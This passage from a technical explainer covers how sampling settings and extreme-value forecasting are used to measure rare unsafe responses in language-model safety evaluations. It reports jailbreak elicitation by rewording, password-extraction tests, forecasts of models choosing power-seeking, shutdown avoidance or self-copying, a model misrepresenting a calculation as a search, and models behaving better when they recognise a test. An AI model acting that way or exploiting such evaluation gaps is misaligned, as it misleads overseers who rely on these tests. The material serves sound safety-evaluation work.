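Orly and colleagues add that using too many temperatures does far more harm than using too few. Their formula doesn't support this. The failure rates are about e^(−K·P_E/2) for the split and e^(−K·P_C) for the compromise, and whichever plan is worse, the penalty for choosing it is the difference between these two rates.

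The *Goldilocks sampling effect* is that only questions with a hardness H near K are sensitive to temperature. Suppose K = 100 and a poor choice of temperature halves p. The chance of solving a question with p = 0.01 falls from 63% to 39%. A question with p = 0.5 is almost certain to be solved either way, and the chance for one with p = 0.0001 only falls from 1% to 0.5%. One more sample adds (1/H)e^(−K/H) to the chance of success, which is greatest at H = K. This gain stays above 37% of its maximum only for H between about K/3 and 6K.

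One temperature can do so well because the questions that matter at a given budget are similarly hard, and similarly hard questions tend to share good temperatures.

### What mixing gained in practice

The best mixture beat each fixed temperature by about 10% at some value of K. Most of that advantage disappeared once Orly and colleagues let the single temperature change with K. These are their LiveCodeBench results for Mistral, as percentages of the questions they included:

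| K | T = 0.3 | T = 0.8 | T = 1.0 | Best single temperature | Even spread | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.6 | 16.4 | 14.3 | 18.6 (T = 0.3) | 16.6 | 18.6 |
| 16 | 38.0 | 47.5 | 46.6 | 47.5 (T = 0.8) | 41.9 | 47.5 |
| 256 | 60.8 | 81.4 | 82.1 | 82.2 (T = 0.9) | 75.9 | 82.2 |
| 512 | 66.0 | 87.9 | 89.1 | 89.1 (T = 1.0) | 83.3 | 89.1 |

An evaluator who chose T = 0.3 because it was best for one sample would lose 23 points at K = 512. Orly and colleagues compared the best mixture of temperatures with the best single temperature for all four models on LiveCodeBench. When they chose and scored both on the same questions, the mixture never won by more than half a point. On held-out questions, it ranged from one point ahead to one point behind.

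The best temperature also differs between models. On HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) tried 12 temperatures and found the highest pass@100 at T = 2.6, far above the 0.8 that suited the small Codex model. On LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-8B solved 50% of the included questions with a single sample at T = 2.0, while GPT-OSS solved under 1%.

The practice questions used for tuning don't have to match the target questions perfectly, though. Orly and colleagues tuned the temperature on each full benchmark, then used it on parts of that benchmark, such as one subject or difficulty level. That temperature did at least 10% worse than the best one for the part in only 15 of 2,688 cases, all with K at 4 or below.

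Their Hi-ToM results deserve less weight. They kept only the questions that a model got right less than 30% of the time at its best temperature, and each question has 15 options. Random guessing would be right 6.7% of the time and solve 67% of these questions within 16 attempts. At its best plain temperature, Mistral was right 6.2% of the time and solved 46.5%. High temperatures suited these questions, probably in part because they made the model guess more widely.

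The same caution applies to an experiment with min-p, a sampling setting that removes any token whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's. At K = 16 on Hi-ToM, adding min-p at T = 2.0 raised Mistral's result to 53.2%, a bigger gain than mixing temperatures gave on LiveCodeBench. Some of the gain may have come from more outputs naming a valid option at all.

Mixing settings may help more when they differ in more than temperature. *Scaling LLM Inference with Optimized Sample Compute Allocation* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2024) describes a method that learns how to divide samples among combinations of model, temperature, language and other choices. The learned mixtures beat the best single combination with 128 times less computation on programming problems and 25 times less on four reasoning tasks. Splitting samples helps when the settings solve different questions, and two models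 are more likely to do so than two temperatures. A large reduction in computation can still correspond to a small gain in accuracy, because pass@K rises slowly once K is large.

### Spending less on easy questions

A fixed mixture wastes most of its samples on questions that the first few samples would have solved. With a reliable scorer, the evaluator can stop sampling each question at its first correct answer and use the remaining samples on the others. This is a simple form of adaptive search, and it works with a binary score.

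Wu and colleagues designed a version for evaluators without a scorer. It drops temperatures 0.1 to 0.3, whose successes also occurred at higher temperatures, and draws one sample at each remaining temperature in each round. It stops sampling a question once the same answer makes up at least 80% of the samples at every temperature. This reduced computation by 27% to 46% on average, depending on the model, usually with little loss of accuracy.

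The exception was again Hi-ToM, where the 1.7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 55% to 42%. This would happen if the model kept giving the same wrong answer, because the rule would stop the search before a rarer correct answer appeared.

Agreement among samples is also a poor way to pick out the correct answer afterwards. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) examined logs of up to 10,000 samples per mathematics problem. For about an eighth of the problems, a correct answer was among the samples but was not the most common one, so a vote missed it. Pass@K counts those problems as solved, so an evaluator without a good scorer will identify correct answers to fewer problems than Pass@K counts.

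Another adaptive option is to show the model its earlier attempts and ask for something different. *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage* found that this did not reliably produce more valid answers than independent sampling.

### When to spread samples evenly

Both temperature studies find that the best temperature varies by question, that a default temperature can leave solvable questions unsolved, and that spreading samples evenly across temperatures is reasonable when the budget is large. They differ on how much a search loses by using one well-chosen temperature instead of several.

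Part of that difference comes from which questions each study counts. Orly and colleagues excluded any question with a peak success rate below 0.1% and stopped at K = 1,024. A question that a model solves once in 1,024 samples has an estimated rate of 0.098%, just under the cut-off. The Goldilocks effect implies that the questions that matter most at Wu and colleagues' pooled budget have success rates near 0.008%, and neither study measured such rates well. The range of efficient temperatures narrows as questions get harder, so mixing temperatures could help more on these questions. But the range narrows slowly, which suggests that the gain would also grow slowly.

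For budgets up to about a thousand samples, an evaluator who has similar questions with known answers should use them to tune a single temperature for the planned number of samples, K. Without such questions, spreading the samples evenly across temperatures is a sensible default, and its disadvantage shrinks as K grows. On LiveCodeBench, the best single temperature solved 4.5% to 52% more questions than an even spread at K = 16, in relative terms, and 1.3% to 8.9% more at K = 1,024. On MATH-500, the difference at K = 1,024 was under 2%.

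The range of temperatures matters as much as how evenly the samples are spread across it. The 52% was for Qwen3-0.6B, which Orly and colleagues sampled at 20 temperatures up to 2.0. At the seven highest, a single sample solved fewer than 1% of the questions, so about a third of the samples were nearly useless. Wu and colleagues stopped at 1.2, which helps explain why they lost little by spreading samples across temperatures, even at small K. A short trial at each temperature is enough to find where the output becomes incoherent, and the evaluator can leave out higher temperatures.

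Spreading samples evenly across temperatures also gives an upper bound on p at each temperature if the search finds nothing, as the grid did in the missing-file example. And it avoids relying on a temperature tuned for correct answers when the target is another kind of response, such as an unsafe instruction, which may be most likely at a different temperature.

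## Sweeping sampling settings in safety tests

Safety researchers send a model harmful requests at several values of temperature, top-p and top-k to see which settings produce the most unsafe answers. Temperature usually matters most in these sweeps, but the size of its effect depends heavily on how the researchers count unsafe answers.

### One parameter at a time

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *S-EVAL*, ran an early sweep on two families of open models, Qwen and LLaMA-2, now several generations old. They drew on a set of 1,000 English prompts and tried temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1, top-p values of 0, 0.5 and 1, and top-k values of 0, 50 and 100, changing one parameter at a time and leaving the other two at their defaults. They scored the answers with a language model they had trained to spot unsafe ones, which had a balanced accuracy of 88% in English. Safety fell gradually as temperature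 or top-p rose. As top-k rose, safety fell at first and then levelled off.

The score could not rise, because Yuan and colleagues counted only prompts that the model had answered safely under greedy decoding (temperature 0). Suppose a model answers 100 of 1,000 prompts unsafely at temperature 0. At temperature 1, 30 of those answers become safe and 30 that were safe become unsafe. The model is 90% safe at both temperatures, but on the 900 prompts it first answered safely, its score falls from 100% to 96.7%. The sweep therefore shows that sampling changes some answers, but not that it makes the models less safe overall.

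Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAFECHAIN*, swept the same three parameters on R1-7B and R1-8B, two small reasoning models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Their safety score, Safe@K, is the share of prompts for which all K responses are safe, with K = 5 by default. R1-7B's score fell from 30% to under 20% as the temperature rose to 1.2, which means the share of prompts that produced at least one unsafe response in five tries rose from 70% to over 80%. Top-p and top-k made little difference to the score.

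That fall may come from only a few prompts. At its default settings, R1-7B had a Safe@K of 28% on 50 prompts from WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, and 15% on 60 prompts from StrongReject, a set of plainer ones. The starting value of 30% is closer to the WildJailbreak result. If the sweep used those 50 prompts, about six of them account for the whole fall.

Jiang and colleagues also tested 12 reasoning models at temperature 0 and at default settings, with temperatures between 0.6 and 1. The average response was safer at the default settings in 16 of the 24 comparisons (12 models on two test sets). The temperature-0 runs used larger versions of the test sets, so the settings were not the only difference, but the results don't suggest that ordinary temperatures make the average response less safe.

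Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a third sweep in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*. Their method, PreSafe, trains a model to decide whether to refuse before it starts reasoning. They applied it to the same two DeepSeek models and swept the settings on StrongReject (313 prompts) and WildJailbreak. Harmful requests succeeded more often as any of the three parameters rose. Temperature had the largest effect, and the success rate on WildJailbreak rose sharply at temperatures above 0.8.

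GPT-4o-mini, the scorer in that sweep, labelled too many answers unsafe. When Chen and colleagues compared four scorers, 23% of the answers it flagged were safe according to the scorers' combined verdict. The success rates are therefore probably too high, though the upward trend could still be real.

### Less stable, but not always less safe

Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, went to higher temperatures, with seven open models, 2,650 prompts and ten samples per prompt at each temperature. They took the prompts that each model refused under greedy decoding and counted how many got at least one coherent answer that wasn't a refusal in ten samples:

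| Temperature | Average of seven models | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 11.4% | 3.2% (Llama 3.1 8B) | 17.2% (Qwen2.5 7B) |
| 1.5 | 16.1% | 5.9% (Llama 3.1 8B) | 25.8% (Gemma 4 E4B) |
| 2.0 | 23.2% | 14.5% (Gemma 4 12B) | 38.2% (Gemma 4 E4B) |

Like the S-Eval scores, these percentages have a one-sided starting point. They also include harmless requests that a model had wrongly refused, since about half the prompts were harmless. Over all the prompts, temperature had much less effect. On the WildJailbreak prompts, which in this study were plain requests, Llama correctly chose whether to refuse or answer 83.8% of the time at temperature 1.0, 84.3% at 1.5 and 82.4% at 2.0.

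*The Instability of Safety* found an effect in the opposite direction. It tested four open models on 876 harmful prompts, sampling each model five times per prompt at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1, for 70,080 responses in all. The models fully complied least often at temperature 1, in 3.0% of responses. The paper suggests that some responses at higher temperatures were too incoherent to count as compliance. But the share of prompts whose five responses got different labels rose from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1.

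The average rate of unsafe answers can stay the same while the chance of seeing at least one rises. Suppose a model always answers 3 of 100 prompts unsafely at temperature 0, and at temperature 1 answers each of 30 prompts unsafely a tenth of the time. The average is 3% in both cases, but with ten samples per prompt, the evaluator finds unsafe answers to 3 prompts at temperature 0 and about 20 at temperature 1. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model will ever answer unsafely should therefore report how many prompts get at least one unsafe answer. Safe@K measures the reverse, the share of prompts for which all K sampled answers are safe.

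The mix of prompts also affects the result. *The Instability of Safety* counted a prompt as inconsistent if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses had the same label. By this measure, 89% of the 112 requests for copyrighted text were inconsistent, by far the highest share of any category, while none of the 15 self-harm prompts were. A test set with many borderline requests will make temperature look more important than one with only flagrant requests.

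### Seven settings or 27

With three values for each of three parameters, a one-at-a-time sweep takes at most nine runs. It takes only seven if each parameter's default is among its three values, because the all-default setting needs to be run only once. A full grid takes 27. The seven runs give estimates of a baseline and six changes from it, two for each parameter. The other 20 settings in the grid change two or three parameters together, so the one-at-a-time sweep can't show whether the effect of one parameter depends on the others.

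Temperature and top-p are very likely to interact, because raising the temperature changes which tokens survive the cut. The three-token example from earlier shows how. These are the probabilities of "deleted", the least likely token:

| Temperature | Top-p 0.5 | Top-p 0.8 | Top-p 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.6% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 9.0% |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 18.6% |

Suppose the defaults are a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.8. Someone who changes one parameter at a time sees only the middle row and the middle column. They conclude that temperature has no effect and that "deleted" never exceeds 9.0%, and they miss the setting where it is twice as likely.

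Howard and colleagues found such an interaction with Llama 3.1 8B, whose only default cut is a top-p of 0.9. In a pilot, a detector flagged 70.5% of its outputs as degenerate text at temperature 1.5 and 99.97% at 2.0. At high temperatures, probability is spread so thinly that the top 90% includes a huge number of unlikely tokens. The other six models also had a default top-k limit of 20 or 64, which Howard and colleagues kept. So top-k may matter little at ordinary temperatures but a great deal at high ones. A sweep of Llama with top-p alone could also have made high temperatures look safe, since gibberish contains no usable instructions.

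A full grid doesn't need more queries than a seven-setting sweep. With 1,350 queries, a 27-cell grid has 50 in each cell and 450 at each temperature, while the sweep has about 193 at each setting. If the parameters don't interact, the grid has more than twice as much data for comparing temperatures. The same holds if only temperature matters, and in tuning neural networks it is common for only a few parameters to matter. An evaluator who has to rerun a whole test set at every setting, and is limited to nine runs, can use them for a three-by-three grid of temperature and top-p.

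### Reporting the worst cell

The grid's weakness is that 50 queries say little about any single cell. Suppose the true rate of unsafe answers is 4% in all 27 cells, so the settings make no difference. The chance that a given cell shows five or more unsafe answers, a rate of at least 10%, is 4.9%. If the cells are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − 0.049)²⁷ ≈ 74%

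On average, the worst cell shows 10.3%, two and a half times the true rate. The problem is smaller in a one-at-a-time sweep with 50 queries per setting, where there is a 30% chance that at least one of the seven settings reaches 10%. Spreading all 1,350 queries over the seven settings reduces that chance to well below 1%. Using the same prompts in every cell reduces the error somewhat, because the cells' results then tend to rise and fall together.

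As in tuning, the remedy is to retest the apparent worst setting with new queries and report only that result. In this example, 200 new queries would produce about eight unsafe answers, for an estimate of 4% and a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 8%. An evaluator who has no money for new queries can at least calculate how likely the worst cell's count is to arise by chance. If every setting had the overall rate of 4%, a cell with eight or more unsafe answers out of 50 would appear somewhere in the grid only about 2% of the time, so such a cell deserves attention.

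Evaluators should still report the worst case when users can choose the setting. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can set its temperature, and someone looking for harmful instructions will use whichever setting works. The average over 27 settings understates what that person can get. Evaluators should still estimate the worst setting's rate from fresh queries. If a company fixes the settings in its product, the relevant rate is the one at those settings.

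Selection is also no problem when the question is whether the model can give the response at all, because one unsafe answer from any cell shows that it can. But the evaluator has to check that the answer really is unsafe. A scorer that wrongly flags 2% of safe answers will flag at least one of 27 safe answers 42% of the time, so this check matters more as the number of cells grows. Howard and colleagues had three people check 50 responses, and for each of the 25 that the automatic scorers had labelled as non-refusals, a majority agreed with the label.

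### Why temperature zero still varies

Many evaluators test at temperature 0 to avoid sampling noise. The same prompt should then always give the same output, but it often doesn't. *The Instability of Safety* compared five runs per prompt at temperature 0. Llama 3.1 8B gave identical text all five times for 73.4% of prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so for 17.6%.

The likely cause is rounding. A graphics chip adds up long lists of numbers to compute each token's score. The order of the additions can depend on how the software groups requests, and rounding can make the total depend on that order. If a machine keeps three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still leaves 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but when two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one scores higher,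 and the model then generates every later token from different preceding text.

Howard and colleagues found that greedy outputs from vLLM, a common program for running open models, could also change depending on which parts of earlier prompts it had kept in memory.

Most of these differences are only in wording, but between 4.9% and 12.0% of prompts, depending on the model, got different labels across the five runs. The scorer, Claude 3.5 Haiku, caused some of this variation. Qwen gave five identical responses to each of 154 prompts, yet the scorer labeled the responses inconsistently for 9 of them. The scorer ran at its default temperature of 1, so evaluators who want repeatable results have to control the scorer as well as the target model.

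A single run at temperature 0 is a fairly good guide to what the model usually does at that temperature. For Llama, a single run matched the majority of five runs 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% of the time at temperature 1. A run at temperature 0 is a much less reliable guide to what the model will do at the temperature its users get.

### When the provider fixes the temperature

Evaluators can't repeat most of these sweeps on leading commercial models. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error if a request sets temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value. A service that silently ignores unsupported settings returns no error, so testers using one should first check whether changing the temperature has any effect, for example by sending one open-ended prompt many times at the lowest and highest temperatures and comparing how varied the outputs are.

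Some older models allow part of a sweep. Anthropic's *Release Notes* tell users of Claude Opus 4.1 to set either temperature or top-p, but not both, and AWS's *Request and Response* gives the same restriction for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Evaluators therefore can't run a grid over the two settings. This doesn't matter when testing what the provider's own users can obtain, because those users have the same restriction. AWS also lists a temperature range of 0 to 1 for Claude models, with 1 as the default. Evaluators can lower the temperature to make those models less random, but can't test the temperatures above 1 where the open models changed most.

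When the temperature is fixed, evaluators can still vary the prompt and often the reasoning settings. According to OpenRouter's *What's New*, users of Claude Sonnet 5 can turn reasoning on or off and set its effort level, but setting a limit on reasoning tokens has no effect.

Reasoning may matter more than temperature. Jiang and colleagues made R1-7B answer without reasoning, using greedy decoding throughout. Its share of safe responses rose from 36.4% to 99.7% on StrongReject and from 49.6% to 89.2% on WildJailbreak. Forcing it to reason for longer than usual raised the share by only 2 to 6 points. R1-7B is a small open model with weak safety training, and changing an effort setting is milder than removing the reasoning, so the effect on a leading commercial model could be much smaller or go the other way. The result is still a good reason to include reasoning effort in a sweep, with the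 same number of repeats at each level.

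## Forecasting rare responses from randomly drawn queries

A test with no hits can miss failures that will occur many times a day once the model is widely used. Jones and colleagues developed a way to forecast such failures from a random sample of queries in which none occurred. The method uses each query's elicitation probability p, the probability that the model gives the target response to that query. Two queries that have produced only misses so far can have very different values of p, such as one in a thousand and one in a billion. The highest values of p in a small sample give some indication of the highest values in a larger one.

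### Three measures of risk

Suppose users will send n queries, and query i has elicitation probability pᵢ. Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities:

- *Worst-query risk* is the largest pᵢ among the n queries.
- *Behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose pᵢ is above a threshold, such as 0.5. It counts only queries that produce the target response routinely.
- *Aggregate risk*, introduced earlier, is the chance of at least one hit when each query gets one output.

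If 10,000 queries each have p = 0.0001, the worst-query risk is only 0.0001 and the behaviour frequency at a threshold of 0.5 is zero, but the aggregate risk is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%. The aggregate risk would also be 63% if one query had p = 0.63 and the other 9,999 had p = 0. A developer could fix the second case by blocking that one query, but in the first case the risk is spread evenly across all 10,000.

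### Fitting a line to the ten highest scores

The forecast has five steps, with natural logarithms throughout:

1. Draw m test queries at random and calculate p for each.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). The score rises with p, from −2.22 at p = 0.0001 to 0.37 at p = 0.5.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate the survival probability S of each, meaning the share of all possible queries that would score higher. For the i-th highest of m scores, S is about i/m.
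4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, to these ten points by least squares.
5. Extend the line to S = 1/n, which gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a, and convert this score back into a probability, p = exp(−exp(−ψ)). The result is the forecast of the worst-query risk among n queries.

Suppose the testers in the missing-file example draw 1,000 user questions and calculate the probability of "I deleted the file" for each. The highest p is one in 10,000, the tenth highest is one in a million, and all ten points lie on a line. The forecasts are then:

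| Number of queries | Score ψ | Forecast of the highest p |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (the test) | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | −1.81 | 1 in 464 |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | −1.00 | 1 in 15 |

A straight line in these units means that every tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log p by the same number, here two thirds.

The same line gives the other two measures. For behaviour frequency, the testers find the n at which the forecast reaches their threshold, and the frequency is 1/n. For aggregate risk, they simulate n queries, taking the common values of p from the test and the rare ones from the line. In this example, if the model answered each of the 1,000 test questions once, the chance of at least one false admission would be about 0.02%. With 100,000 questions, the chance would be roughly 10%, even though the highest p for any single question is only 1.7%.

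The forecast depends heavily on a few queries. If the highest p in the test had been one in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000, a line through the highest and tenth-highest points would give a forecast of 18% for 100,000 queries instead of 1.7%. Fitting all ten points reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

### Why the points might lie on a line

The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws tends towards one of three distributions as the number of draws grows. One of them is the Gumbel distribution, for which

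P(maximum ≤ x) = exp(−e^(−(x−μ)/β))

where μ sets its location and β its spread. Write ε for e^(−(x−μ)/β). The chance that the maximum exceeds x is 1 − e^(−ε), which is very nearly ε when x is large. Its logarithm is therefore about −(x − μ)/β, a straight line in x. The chance that the highest of k scores exceeds a large x is about k times the chance that a single score does. Going from the maximum to single scores therefore only subtracts log k, and the line stays straight.

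Jones and colleagues expect a Gumbel distribution, rather than one of the other two, because of an analogy with training. When developers train a language model with more computation, the logarithm of its average loss falls linearly with the logarithm of the computation. The loss is −log p for the text the model should predict. Searching more queries for the highest p is also a kind of optimisation, so log(−log p) might fall linearly with log n. The analogy makes this linear relationship plausible but doesn't prove it.

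A Gumbel limit also doesn't guarantee that one line holds over a long distance. If the scores follow a normal distribution, their maximum tends towards a Gumbel. The top 1% of scores then start 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, and the top 0.1% start at 3.09. A line through those two points puts the start of the top 0.001% at 4.62, but the true value is 4.26. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that curvature can bias the method either way. Forecasts are too high when the tail thins out faster than the line, as here, and too low when it thins out more slowly.

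### Forecasts for requests about dangerous substances

Jones and colleagues ran their main test on ten chemical and nine biological substances. For each substance, they generated 100,000 queries designed to draw out one piece of harmful information, using a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had not trained to refuse. The target models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, all now several generations old. For most forecasts, p was the probability that the target model would produce one fixed sentence containing the information.

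They then split the queries into test sets of 100 to 1,000 and separate, larger sets of 10,000 to 90,000 to represent deployment. Since they had calculated p for every query, they could compare each forecast with the true maximum. The largest sets allow few comparisons, because 100,000 queries are enough for only one test set of 1,000 with a deployment set of 90,000.

The baseline was a log-normal model, which fits a normal distribution to all the test scores instead of a line to the top ten. These are the mean errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low:

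| Quantity | Line through the top ten | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 means a forecast is off by a factor of 50, and an error of 2.4 means a factor of about 250. But 72% of the line's forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten. For the mean error to be 1.7, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. An evaluator who makes one forecast can't tell which group it belongs to.

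The paper's introduction reports a higher figure of 86% within a factor of ten for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The 72% covers every combination of sizes, including forecasts from only 100 queries to as many as 900 times that number. Increasing the test from 100 queries to 1,000 reduced the line's mean error by 0.68 but the baseline's by only 0.08.

The line's forecasts of worst-query risk were too low 34% of the time, against 72% for the baseline. Forecasting too high is usually safer than forecasting too low, which could lead a developer to release a dangerous model. Schwarzer and Niekum trace part of the upward bias to step 3. The highest test score is on average rarer than the formula assumes, so the fitted scores rise too quickly as queries get rarer.

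For behaviour frequency, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of a key word in the target sentence, given the words before it, because the probability of the whole sentence rarely crossed a threshold. They forecast only frequencies so low that the test set was not expected to contain a query that crossed the threshold. Averaging the forecasts from many random test sets cut the line's error from 0.80 to 0.38 but barely changed the baseline's. Much of the line's error therefore came from which queries happened to be in the test set.

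### Counting hits instead of calculating probabilities

Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku to include other wordings of the same information. They sampled outputs and counted those that contained the key word anywhere. They used 10,000 queries and took 100 outputs from each, or 500 for substances where fewer than ten queries had produced a hit. They left out substances for which one of the first 100 queries already had a p of 0.5 or more.

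The mean error for worst-query risk was 0.17 powers of ten, about a factor of 1.5. Using the highest p in the test as the forecast gave an error of 0.47. When p stayed below 0.5 in the test but exceeded it in the larger set, the forecast also exceeded 0.5 in 75% of cases.

This error isn't comparable with the 1.7 for fixed sentences, because the probabilities were much higher. With 100 outputs per query, the smallest observable p above zero is 0.01, whereas fixed sentences can have probabilities of one in a million or less. The deployment sets were also smaller, at 1,000 to 10,000 queries. The test shows that the line can work for a broader target response, but only where that response is fairly common.

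Sampling noise can also create the appearance of a tail when all queries have the same risk. Suppose 1,000 queries all have p = 0.01 and each gets 100 outputs. About three of them will show five or more target responses, an apparent p of at least 5%, and the rest of the top ten will mostly show four. A line fitted to those ten points would forecast that the worst-query risk rises with the number of queries, but the true value is 1% for any number. Estimating p for the top queries again from new outputs corrects this error, as it does for the worst cell of a grid.

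The computation is also considerable, since 10,000 queries with 100 outputs each require a million outputs. A real test of 1,000 queries would need 100,000. Jones and colleagues suggest stopping early on queries that are unlikely to reach the top ten, which would add an adaptive step to a random search. They also suggest favouring harmful outputs during sampling and correcting for the bias afterwards.

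### Forecasts of misaligned choices

Companies often adapt a model to a job with a system prompt, instructions that come before the user's messages. Jones and colleagues tested whether some of these prompts would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose harmful actions. They had the model write about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in 21 fields, such as sales and medicine, with different tones and levels of detail. They combined the prompts with 107 two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. In this test, p was the probability that the model chose the misaligned option.

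The line's forecasts of the highest p were off by 0.05 on average, against 0.12 for the log-normal baseline. Many of these forecasts were easy because some prompts in the test already had a high p. When no prompt in the test had a p above 0.5, the average error was 0.14 for the line and 0.18 for the baseline. When Jones and colleagues combined answers to ten questions into one measure, the two methods did about equally well. The line did much better on behaviour frequency, with a mean error of 1.05 powers of ten against the baseline's 4.10.

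These results extend the method to ordinary instructions written without harmful intent. But a model's choice between two written options is easier to measure than its misbehaviour during a long task, and may not predict it.

### Choosing between a cheap and a costly query writer

Forecasts can also help an evaluator decide how to spend a budget. In another experiment, Jones and colleagues compared two models that wrote queries, with the aim of finding the query with the highest p. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote better queries than Claude 3.5 Haiku, but Jones and colleagues assumed that Sonnet cost 10 to 100 times as much. The evaluator saw 100 to 1,000 queries from each model, forecast the highest p that each would reach within the budget, and chose the model with the higher forecast.

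For example, a budget might cover 50,000 queries from Haiku or 5,000 from Sonnet. In one case, Sonnet's highest p was larger for any given number of queries and grew faster with more queries, but the forecasts correctly favoured Haiku because the budget covered ten times as many of its queries.

Across 223 combinations of budget, price and test size, the forecasts were right about which writer was better 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the writer that won more often. The forecasts were right 79% of the time when the two writers' results differed by more than a factor of 100, so mistakes were more common when choosing the wrong writer made less difference.

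The trial queries also add to the cost. At a price ratio of 100, a hundred queries from Sonnet cost as much as 10,000 from Haiku, which was the entire smallest budget. Jones and colleagues report that their forecasts run slightly high, and more so the further they extend. The cheaper writer's forecast always extends further, so the comparison tends to favour it. The method is most useful when the evaluator has a large budget and can reuse the trial queries in the main search. It also assumes that both writers are fixed, whereas an evaluator could train one to write better queries.

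### When users' queries differ from the test's

All these forecasts assume that test queries and deployment queries are independent draws from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues ensured this in their experiments by drawing both sets from the same pool. But even if users behave exactly as they did during the test, a random test may miss a rare kind of query. If one query in 10,000 is of a particularly dangerous kind, a test of 1,000 has only a 9.5% chance of including one, while 100,000 deployment queries will include about ten. If the test misses that kind, the fitted line describes only the other kinds of query.

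Schwarzer and Niekum found a problem of this sort with toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real users' conversations with ChatGPT. They defined p as the probability that a response began with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest p was too low for all 11 open models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. Jones and colleagues' forecasts were more often too high. One likely reason for the difference is that Jones and colleagues used a single instruction to generate all their queries for a given substance, while real users' prompts are much more varied.

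Forecasts did even worse when the test contained only mild queries. In a second experiment, Schwarzer and Niekum told a model to keep a password secret and tested it with prompts that tried to extract it. When the test used only the mildest kind of prompt and deployment used the other kinds, the squared forecast error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. They propose fine-tuning the model until its highest scores are easier to extrapolate. This cut the squared error about 60-fold in the password experiment, but it requires the ability to train the target model.

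People who want a harmful answer also change their queries in response to refusals, and Jones and colleagues leave such adaptive users out of their forecasts. Slightly rewording a query can greatly raise the chance of a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request to Phi-4, a small open model, the most effective rewording raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. A user who tried all 25 rewordings ten times each (250 queries) would have at least an 88% chance of getting a harmful answer. Repeating the original request about a million times would give a 63% chance.

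Angell and colleagues also forecast worst-query risk, but their p is the estimated chance of a harmful answer rather than of a fixed sentence. For each threshold τ, they take F(τ), the share of test queries with p at or below τ, and calculate the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ as 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. The forecasts matched the results well, but the test was easier than Jones and colleagues'. The deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the test set, and the random split could put rewordings of the same request in both. The formula also has no fitted tail, so it can't forecast a p higher than any in the test set.

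Developers can reduce the mismatch by testing on real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took conversations with OpenAI's earlier models and had a new model write the next reply. They used the rate of misbehaviour in those replies to forecast the rate after release. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 1.75 with recent conversations and 2.44 with WildChat, which dates from 2023 and 2024. The older prompts made the forecasts less accurate but still useful, at least for failures common enough to measure.

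A forecast can be wrong even when the test prompts match real ones, if the system around the model differs. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting how often it would use a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of this error to differences between the test system and the real one.

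Their method also counts failures directly, so it can't reliably measure very rare ones. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a test of one million. A developer could instead calculate p for a fixed response on each real conversation and extrapolate the tail as Jones and colleagues do. This would forecast rarer failures from realistic queries, but the forecast would still depend on the line staying straight beyond the observed data.

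In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the chance of extreme outputs, such as very long ones, under an artificial distribution of prompts that other researchers can reproduce. The estimates varied considerably with the choice of distribution, even for the same target model. Eshra and colleagues therefore offer them for comparing models under the same conditions, not for predicting the rates users would experience in deployment.

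### When the model recognises the test

Even a test with the right mix of topics can give the wrong rates if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves better than usual. Suppose that, in the earlier example, every p falls to a tenth of its usual value when the model detects a test. The testers would then forecast a highest p of 0.28% among 100,000 queries, when the true figure is 1.7%. Drawing more test queries would make the forecast more precise but would not correct this error.

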